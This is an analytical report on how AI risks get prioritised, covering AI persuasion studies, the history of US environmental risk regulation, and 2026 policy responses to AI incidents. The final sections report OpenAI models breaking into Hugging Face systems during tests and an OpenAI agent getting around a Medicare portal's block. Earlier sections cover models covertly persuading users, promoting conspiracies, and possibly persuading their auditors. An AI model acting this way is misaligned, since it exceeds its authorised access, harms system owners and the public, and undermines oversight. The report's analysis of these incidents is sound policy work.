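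| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The AI wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people who heard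 more inaccurate claims were barely more likely to suspect that their partner had made things up.

In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg has described slowing models down as a concrete step for companies and regulators. This would also hinder most other uses, which benefit from long, instant answers, and a campaign running its own copy of a model could ignore the limit.

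The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. So a conversation in the last week of a campaign could still affect a vote, but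 one conversation is unlikely to change someone's politics permanently.

Models can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models told to promote the theory raised belief in it substantially, and models told to debunk it lowered belief. Instructing a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

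In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the conspiracy theories. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework by then, so a company can evidently maintain a safeguard against a risk it doesn't track. But the safeguard has limits. A later model, GPT-5.4, was among those that argued for policies in Hackenburg's experiments, and a misleading case for an ordinary policy is harder to recognise than a conspiracy theory.

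### From the laboratory to the electorate

In these experiments, the persuader and the participant gave each other their full attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. The study randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave them chatbots for eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot and then a single, openly persuasive conversation.

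Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

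The finding is important but narrow. The covert chatbot could argue its position only when the subject came up, so the tiny effect may partly reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Someone who asks about an election every day would give it more chances. A 1-point effect also isn't necessarily negligible. If a chatbot with 100 million users had the same effect on all of them, a million people would change sides. An outside campaign couldn't easily do this, but the company that runs the chatbot could, as could a government able to pressure that company.

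Outside campaigns have the opposite problem, because they can argue openly but few people listen. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Cost estimates from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) support this. Their paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, considers both whether a message reaches voters and whether they accept it. As Simon reports their estimates, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, a worthwhile saving but hardly a major change in what campaigns can do.

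The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a rough test of AI persuasion. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli cites a campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 percent replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 voters for every 10,000 contacted.

Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, over 90 percent of it in support of Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Tadepalli adds that polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what would be expected if the advertisements had caused a late swing. This is weak evidence, because many factors affect election results and the Republicans might have done even worse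 without the advertisements. Generating a video, such as one of an opponent inside a Trojan horse, is also a different capability from persuading someone through argument.

Tadepalli makes a similar point about foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that had used its models covered five. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch.

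### Was the removal a mistake?

In 2023, OpenAI mainly feared that a highly persuasive model would dramatically affect elections. Models have since become more persuasive than world-champion debaters, at least in text, but there is still no good evidence of such an effect, so OpenAI was probably right not to make persuasion a reason for blocking releases. The experiments also support its view that persuasion fits the framework badly. Persuasiveness is easy to measure, but a test of it is a poor guide to severe harm if the effect can be 21 points in one setting and 1 point in another.

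The decision looks worse judged by what was known in April 2025, before any of this evidence from 2026 existed. OpenAI could also have taken the milder option of moving persuasion to the Research Categories, as it did with nuclear assistance. That would have committed it to more research and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI gave no reason for not doing so, and it lost its public scale for rating persuasion just as models were overtaking the best human persuaders.

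The new name is better in one respect. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that persuades someone to donate to Save the Children or to give up a conspiracy theory isn't doing harm, but a rule against persuasiveness would cover both cases. In practice the line is hard to draw, because a fast stream of claims, some of them false, can look like good reasons to the listener.

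Almost all of this evidence concerns mass politics, where attention is scarce and a campaign has to persuade many people. Neither obstacle applies to persuading an official or engineer who works with an AI model all day and whose single decision could matter greatly. Hackenburg and colleagues mention an especially awkward case, in which an AI system with the wrong objectives persuades its auditors. The EU's Code explicitly covers such people, but the examples in OpenAI's definition are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns aimed at the public.

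## Did older risk regulators follow public worry or estimated harm?

Environmental regulators had to choose between risks long before anyone did so for AI capabilities. Industry used thousands of chemicals, more than any agency could study, and voters cared intensely about a few of them. In the 1980s and 1990s, American officials and economists compared the regulators' choices with estimates of the harm each problem caused.

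### Why some risks worry people more than others

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised years of surveys in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards, from nuclear power to bicycles, on qualities such as how new each one was and how much control people had over it. Most of the ratings reflected two factors. One was dread, which is strongest for risks that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once or fall on people who get none of the benefits. The other was unfamiliarity, which is strongest for risks that are new, invisible or slow to take effect.

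The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths much more closely than the public's did. In one survey of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth. By Slovic's measures, AI help with biological weapons should worry people a great deal and online fraud rather little.

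Slovic's surveys help explain what people fear, but not how a fear turns into a law. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) proposes a mechanism that combines the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, with two social processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the belief that others seem to hold, which makes the belief look even more widespread. In a reputational cascade, people publicly endorse a belief, whatever they privately think, to avoid becoming unpopular.

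The two processes reinforce each other. Each new statement about a risk makes examples easier to recall, which convinces more people, who then make statements of their own. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, officials or companies that deliberately try to start such a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They also think that joining in can be reasonable, since someone with no time to study toxicology may do best to listen to the neighbours.

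### From a leaking canal to a federal law

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, a chemical company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste in it, covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. The area became a neighbourhood with a school, a playground and more than 200 houses. In 1976, after several wet years, the canal overflowed. A local problem then became a national priority in six steps:

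1. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this in early 1978 but said the water was safe to drink. Local newspapers carried front-page stories about residents' fears.
2. Lois Gibbs, a housewife living in the area, went from door to door organising protests. The health department published figures that showed no unusual illness, but didn't explain them, so residents relied on each other's accounts.
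3. In August 1978, the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and proposed moving pregnant women and children under two. Residents took the precaution as proof of danger and asked why everyone else should stay. The governor, who was fighting a close election, agreed to move 239 families.
4. Doubt became costly. Some scientists said that people were exaggerating the danger, but anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked being accused of a cover-up. In 1980, a panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, and this made almost no difference.
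5. In May 1980, the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a study had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone had leaked the study before other scientists could review it. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.
6. Polls found that 80 percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned dumps. Before the end of the year, Congress had passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean them up.

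Kuran and Sunstein consider this an expensive mistake, but the case is less clear than they suggest. Follow-up studies found no abnormal pattern of illness among residents, and in 1982 the EPA analysed 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater without finding evidence of contamination. In 2011, however, researchers from New York's health department reported more premature births than expected among families who had lived beside the canal. Superfund also covers more than a thousand other sites, so it could be a good law even if Love Canal was harmless.

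The EPA had begun drafting a law on abandoned waste before the story broke in 1978, and the publicity helped it pass. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studies this effect in earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls such disasters focusing events because they suddenly make citizens and policymakers pay attention to a problem.

Some of these events change policy much more than others. According to Birkland, outrage over the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over how to regulate spill cleanup. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. An event seems to change policy most when the damage is visible and a policy proposal already exists.

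A law can also last longer than the public worry about a risk. Gallup (2000) found that Americans were less concerned about ocean pollution than in 1989, when the spill was in the news, but the law Congress passed after the spill was still in force.

### The EPA ranks its own problems

In *Unfinished Business* (1987), EPA tried to find out whether it was working on the right problems. Morgenstern (1987), who headed the agency's policy analysis office, described the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*. About 75 of the agency's managers and experts divided environmental problems into 31 areas and spent around nine months comparing them. They formed four groups, each of which ranked the areas by one type of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damaged materials and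 poor visibility. They didn't combine the four rankings.

The groups used data where they could, but relied on judgement more than they had expected. For example, the agency had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category. The experts had to guess whether the 30 were typical or whether earlier researchers had studied the worst ones first.

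No problem ranked high for all four types of risk. When the staff compared the rankings with the agency's programmes and with national polls, they found some large mismatches:

| Problem | Risk, as ranked by EPA staff | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | High for cancer and other illness | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for cancer and other illness | Low | Medium |
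| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
| Pesticides | High for three types, or at least medium for all four | Low | Medium |
| Abandoned hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Active hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

The staff concluded that the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to their own estimates of risk. The priorities didn't always match public opinion, however. For example, accidental releases of toxic chemicals received little effort, even though the public was very worried about accidents at chemical plants and the staff ranked such releases as a high risk.

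Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, is the clearest case of neglect. According to *EPA's perspective on risks from residential radon exposure*, it tied for first in the cancer ranking with workers' exposure to carcinogens. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) argued that psychological, social and cultural processes can magnify or mute public concern about a risk. Radon had most of the qualities that would mute concern. It is natural and has no smell, it collects in people's own homes, and no company is to blame.

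A mismatch between risk and effort isn't always a mistake. EPA staff ranked the risks that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already working hard on it. Morgenstern cites water pollution from factories and towns, which might get worse again if the EPA eased its controls. He didn't think this explained the mismatch for hazardous waste, where the risks seemed low even though the agency had not spent years reducing them.

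Public worry reached the EPA mainly through legislation, often years later, rather than through officials responding directly to polls. Congress had given the agency nine major laws to administer, some with detailed deadlines, and did not accept "we were working on something more important" as an excuse for missing a deadline. Superfund was already six years old when EPA staff ranked abandoned waste sites as a medium or low risk.

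Established programmes also had an advantage that had little to do with public opinion. Their accumulated measurements, engineering studies and staff helped them argue for more money. Someone proposing work on a new problem had less data and so a weaker case.

### What the agency did next

William Reilly, who became head of the EPA in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside scientists, to review the 1987 study and compare the risks again using newer data. The board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), urged the agency to concentrate on the best opportunities to reduce risk. Reilly used the report to start a national debate. In 1991, the editor of the agency's magazine, *EPA Journal*, asked whether Congress and the EPA should rely more on science to set priorities, and whether the science was good enough.

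Reilly could start a debate about priorities, but he couldn't redirect the EPA's spending. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out that the agency had little freedom to set priorities across the dozen or so laws that gave it authority, because each had its own philosophy and standards. *Cleaning Up Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1996) reports that Superfund spending rose from under $400 million in 1985 to over $1.4 billion in 1995. Congress had enlarged the programme in 1986, shortly before the staff finished their ranking, and the ranking did not reverse that decision.

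Campaigners also used the EPA study in a political argument that had little to do with radon. They wanted cost-benefit analysis of environmental rules to be compulsory, and cited the study as evidence that the existing rules were wasteful.

### Which waste sites got the strictest cleanups?

The EPA's staff compared whole programmes, while Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) studied decisions within one of them in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, using data on 130 hazardous waste sites. For each site, regulators had chosen a target risk, the level of risk they would accept after the cleanup. Viscusi and Hamilton tested how well efficiency, local politics and known biases in how people perceive risk explained the regulators' decisions.

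Politics and biases largely explained the target risks. Regulators showed signs of the availability heuristic and of anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls later judgements towards it. They also did not distinguish between people already living with the contamination and hypothetical people who might be exposed to it one day. An Independent Institute review of the economists' book on Superfund lists environmental groups, local legislators' voting records and voter turnout among the political influences.

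Viscusi and Hamilton also looked at the cost of preventing each case of cancer. They used quantile regression, which can show whether a factor matters more at one end of a range than at the other. Political factors affected the cost per case most in the least efficient cleanups.

Hamilton and Viscusi's *How costly is "clean"?* (1999), a companion study of 150 sites, estimated that most Superfund cleanups would each prevent less than a tenth of a cancer case, at a cost of more than $100 million per case. The programme as a whole cost $2.2 billion for 731 cases, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, or about $3 million per case. The average was much lower because a minority of sites accounted for almost all the cancer. If each of the 150 sites had prevented a tenth of a case, the total would have been only 15. Superfund's biggest problem was therefore that regulators spent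 heavily on sites where there was little risk to remove.

These studies have two weaknesses. Politically active communities differ from others in many ways, and some may have known about exposures that the official risk assessments missed. The economists also counted little besides cancer, because data on other illnesses were scarce. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* points out that the main danger at old mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean, is often nervous system damage from lead. By the economists' measure, a cleanup that protects children from lead but prevents no cancer would look like a waste of money.

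### Is the public wrong?

Slovic thought that ordinary people's idea of risk was richer than the experts', and that experts should respect it. In a count of deaths, a skier who breaks her neck and a child poisoned by a buried dump are equal losses. Most people see a difference, because the skier chose the risk and could have stopped at any time. Families at Love Canal did not know what was under their gardens, could not remove it and could hardly sell their houses. Fairness also mattered, because the company had saved money on disposal and left the residents with the waste. Someone who prioritises waste sites for these reasons is not misjudging probabilities, so better mortality data would not change their mind.

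Expert rankings depend on values too. The EPA's staff deliberately left out whether a risk was voluntary or fairly shared, and the benefits of the activity that caused it. They still had to decide whether harm in the distant future should count for less than harm today, and where one problem ended and another began. If chemicals leak from a dump into a town's wells, for example, analysts can count the harm under hazardous waste or drinking water, and the choice affects how both problems rank.

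Morgenstern admitted that the agency didn't know whether a small chance of birth defects among people not yet born matters more than frequent stomach illness today. Science also couldn't settle which of the 31 problems was the worst, because the answer depended on how much one cared about cancer compared with, say, wetlands.

This is a good defence of the public's values but a weaker one of the priorities that resulted. Workers often have little real choice about the chemicals they handle, and their employers get much of the benefit, yet the EPA put little effort into workers' exposure. Another agency had the main responsibility for workplaces, which helps explain this but has nothing to do with fairness. Fairness also doesn't seem to justify favouring a neighbourhood with high voter turnout, since people who don't vote can be poisoned just as easily and have the same claim to protection.

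Kuran and Sunstein agree with the other side that policy should reflect people's considered values, including how much uncertainty they will tolerate, and that a cascade can draw attention to a problem that officials have neglected for years. They object to laws based on false beliefs, so they want civil servants to be better protected from sudden public pressure. But someone would still have to decide which public demands reflect considered values and which are only panic, and civil servants' own values could influence that decision.

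### What carries over to AI

These mechanisms should mostly carry over to AI, because they depend on how people, journalists and legislators behave rather than on the type of hazard. For instance, OpenAI's decision to revise its safety framework after the Hugging Face break-in looks like a typical response to a focusing event.

AI regulators will probably also favour risks they have data on. Morgenstern reports a complaint that the EPA had become so good at estimating cancer risks that it neglected ecological damage, which it could not quantify. OpenAI's measurability test could similarly lead to neglect of AI capabilities that are hard to measure. Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify, and that it can make policy choices look like technical ones. An AI institute could therefore neglect a serious risk because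 nobody had a good test for it, even if the institute ignored public opinion completely.

The EPA's staff could see the mismatch in 1987 but still had to meet the deadlines Congress had set. The British and American AI institutes have few duties set by law, so they can change direction much faster. This helps if new evidence appears, but it also makes it easier for a minister to redirect them for political reasons.

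The biggest difference is in the evidence. For many pollutants, environmental regulators could measure how much was in the air or water, estimate how many people were exposed, and use animal experiments or workers' health records to predict how many would get cancer. Morgenstern admits that the data were often poor, but the agency could at least use cancer cases as a common unit for comparing very different problems.

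No such data exist for the most feared AI capabilities. Nobody can calculate the annual death rate from AI-assisted biological attacks, because there is no series of past attacks to use. Experts have to estimate the probability of something unprecedented, using models that may be out of date within months. A mismatch between AI regulators' priorities and an expert ranking is therefore weaker evidence of a mistake than the mismatch at the EPA was, because the ranking could easily be wrong.

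AI regulators also have good reason to react more strongly to events than older risk regulators did. At Love Canal, officials could learn more about the danger from soil samples than from the news. When an AI agent breaks out of a test environment for the first time, the incident may be the best evidence anyone has.

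## How far have public events steered attention in AI?

According to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. That order had required developers to test their models and report to the government. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking abilities.

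### From Mythos to an executive order

The American events took about four months:

- April: Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 vetted organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI put similar limits on its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- May: CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, made new testing agreements with AI companies.
- 21 May: Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models but postponed it. He didn't want to do anything that could impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.
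- 2 June: Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it was extending Mythos to about 200 organisations.
- 10 June: The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a binding directive on how federal agencies should deal with software flaws.
- August: The administration finished the voluntary testing framework that the order had called for, but did not publish it.

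Unlike Love Canal or the Exxon Valdez, Mythos wasn't a disaster and had no victims. At first the public had little to go on except Anthropic's description of the model, but results soon supported that description. R&D World (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Across the Glasswing partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

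The order doesn't mention Mythos, but there is good circumstantial evidence of a link. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) credits Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber with "effectively reshaping the administration's approach", and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also treats the order as a response to Mythos and other powerful models. The administration disliked AI regulation, but it started asking for early access to models soon after one with striking hacking abilities appeared, and it asked only for access to models that are good at hacking. If officials had become more worried about AI in general, they would probably have written a broader order.

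Mythos seems to have put government reviews of AI models on the agenda, but political bargaining then determined how much the government could demand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. Tom's Hardware reports that an even earlier draft would have made the reviews compulsory. Mondaq describes the signed order as a compromise between officials who worried about national security and officials who opposed regulation.

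### A hacking test decides which models count

The order gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be covered. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model after the government's voluntary review.

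A model qualifies under the order only through its cyber capability, so one that could coach a novice through making a dangerous biological virus would not qualify on that basis, however well it did so. This may matter less than it seems, because the best general-purpose models tend to be good at many things, including hacking. The order's text in the Federal Register also doesn't restrict what agencies may test once they have access. But a specialised model could fail to qualify. In April, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, because of biosecurity concerns, and a model like that might do badly on a hacking benchmark.

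Some critics object to what the order leaves out. Biometric Update points out that it adds no protections for privacy, civil liberties or consumers, or against discrimination. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order has most of the structure a workable system needs, but that the government should have made it mandatory.

Others object to who does the testing. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects to an intelligence agency judging commercial models in secret, though not to cyber defence itself. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives government auditors no role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside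 the agency can catch a mistake. It recommends involving federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that the government could use a role in choosing the trusted partners to punish companies it was in conflict with, Tom's Hardware reports. His worry is plausible because, shortly before Anthropic released Mythos to its partners, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued.

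In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, some of the Atlantic Council specialists defend the order. Brookie calls it a serious policy that the government can build on. DeBlanc-Knowles thinks that under the order developers know what the government expects, instead of having to invent a process as Anthropic did for Mythos, and the government gets time to protect its own systems before a model's release.

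The second benefit is probably the best argument for a trigger based on hacking alone. If officials learn in advance that a model can break into a common operating system, engineers can use the 30 days to fix the flaws. Thirty days' notice of a model that can help make a virus is much less useful, because no one can develop and distribute a vaccine in a month. So a cyber-only trigger could make sense even to someone who thinks biological risks are worse.

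The case for secrecy is weaker. A Semafor columnist argues that the government has little to hide, since nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. The columnist says the real purpose is to give officials a head start on new attacks and defences, which they would want to keep private anyway. That justifies keeping the test questions secret, but it's much less clear why the public can't know which models the framework covers or what happens to a model that scores too high.

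Semafor, citing people who spoke to Politico, adds that the vetting would cover only top American models. That leaves out cheap models and Chinese open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. R&D World quotes Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of an AI start-up, as saying that small models can't yet find flaws and do cybersecurity work on their own. If he is right, the gap is tolerable for now, but models improve quickly.

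### How much force did the order add?

The order is voluntary, though companies may find it hard to refuse. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out could be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to other companies' models. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, even though the framework was still secret.

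The clearest legal duty to follow from the order applies to federal agencies, not AI developers. According to Biometric Update, CISA linked its 10 June directive to the use of AI to find and exploit flaws faster, and told agencies not to rely mainly on fixed severity scores when deciding which flaws to deal with first. The order created no new fund for detecting flaws with AI, but directed the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for it.

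### Two shocks at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it announced several new safeguards and said it would revise its safety framework. It cited both the break-in and the Astra finding, so it's hard to tell how much each mattered.

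The order of events offers a little evidence of what prompted OpenAI to act. Immediately after the break-in, and before it had published any finding about Astra, OpenAI suspended work in its research clusters in which advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then widened its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in. This adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computation monitored. These changes address a weakness that the break-in had exposed.

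Astra is different, because OpenAI already had a rule for it. Under the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI must have safeguards while developing a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release it. So some of the slowdown in August would probably have happened without the break-in. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI may be the first leading company to commit to slowing down one of its own models because of cyber risks. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn a broader promise to pause.

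According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. A company in its position would say this whether or not it was true, but the existing rule on Critical models makes the statement more believable.

### The breach that Australia heard about three months later

On 18 June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine requested data from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal refused some requests, and the agent found a way around the block. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent had also visited three other Australian government websites, but the deputy prime minister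 said those visits appeared entirely normal.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review it had started because of Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026), and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public later that month. The harm had not changed since June, but by late September the government and the public knew about it.

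The political response was large, given that Albanese called the direct implications minor. On 10 November, his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It also announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that break security rules, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm.

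None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce its legislation in 2027. The recommendations are for officials to consider a reporting rule, but they create no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

The breach looks like a turning point when the new plans are compared with the government's position in December 2025. Its National AI Plan had dropped a proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and relied instead on existing laws and an advisory institute with A$30 million in funding, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Eleven months later, the government wanted mandatory rules and a regulator.

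But the government had started to change its mind before it heard from OpenAI. It created an Office of AI in July to oversee national standards. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that ministers had already toughened their language and that the country was preparing AI laws to start in 2027. The breach probably made those laws stricter, and it may have added the penalties and the possible new crime.

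### Did the events change the lists?

The timing of additions to official lists suggests that public events mostly did not decide which AI capabilities get attention. Several capabilities were already listed before Mythos. OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity and biological weapons since its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and AI self-improvement as a separate category since April 2025. The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks in June 2025, and the EU's Code of Practice made cyber offence a mandatory subject in July 2025.

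News coverage alone doesn't easily explain why regulators pay attention to biology. It has been near the top of almost every list for years, even though no AI-assisted biological attack has dominated the headlines. Biological threats have the qualities that Slovic found people dread, so salience in a broader sense could still help to explain biology's position. ChatGPT's release in 2022 may also have mattered. It made AI famous a year before OpenAI published its first framework, which might otherwise have looked different or come later.

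The events had a clearer effect on how strongly officials acted on a listed capability. Of the three capabilities OpenAI tracked in early 2026, only hacking then became the subject of a major public event, and only hacking triggers early access under the June order. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic urged leading companies to consider a coordinated pause, partly because AI systems might soon be able to design their successors. No comparable federal arrangement followed for self-improvement, which was also on OpenAI's list.

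This comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a single case. Models had become much better at hacking, so an official who ignored the news and read only test results might also have started with hacking. The narrow focus may not last, since the bill Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November would cover help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats.

The events also drew attention to what AI agents do without being asked, which the lists had treated as secondary. At Hugging Face and in Australia, no criminal was misusing a model. One of the Australian recommendations is to consider compulsory reports of "misaligned behaviour", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and OpenAI's new monitoring looks for unauthorised access by its own models. The EU's Code already covered loss of control, and OpenAI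 already had long-range autonomy among its Research Categories, but had promised only to study that risk. OpenAI now pages staff when a model appears to cross a critical security boundary, and expects them to stop the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

### An event can also be evidence

Sometimes an event should greatly change the estimate of a risk. The size of the change should depend on how much more likely the event was if the risk is high than if it is low. People who complain that regulators chase headlines often assume that an event changes only how a risk feels.

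Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI companies are bad at containing their models during tests. If they are bad at it, a serious break-out has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given year. If they are good at it, the chance is 5 percent. After one break-out, the official should raise the 20 percent to about 71 percent:

0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.71

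Moving containment from a minor concern to a major one would then be a sensible response to the evidence. But the official should update only once for each break-out, however many news stories cover it, because a hundred articles about Hugging Face contain little more evidence about containment than one good article.

By this standard, the Hugging Face break-in was very informative, because few outsiders had known that a company's internal tests could endanger somebody else's systems. It also led to more discoveries. Axios reported that Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's review found the Medicare breach.

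Mythos provided evidence of what AI could do. On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Assumptions about cyber risk could now become outdated in months, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). Officials who had planned for slower change had good reason to revise their plans.

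The Medicare breach added less to what people knew about AI agents, because Hugging Face had already shown that they could break into outside systems. A similar breach in Norway would have revealed just as much about the models but would hardly have caused the same uproar in Canberra. That part of the reaction seems due to salience, though a government also has a special responsibility for its own systems.

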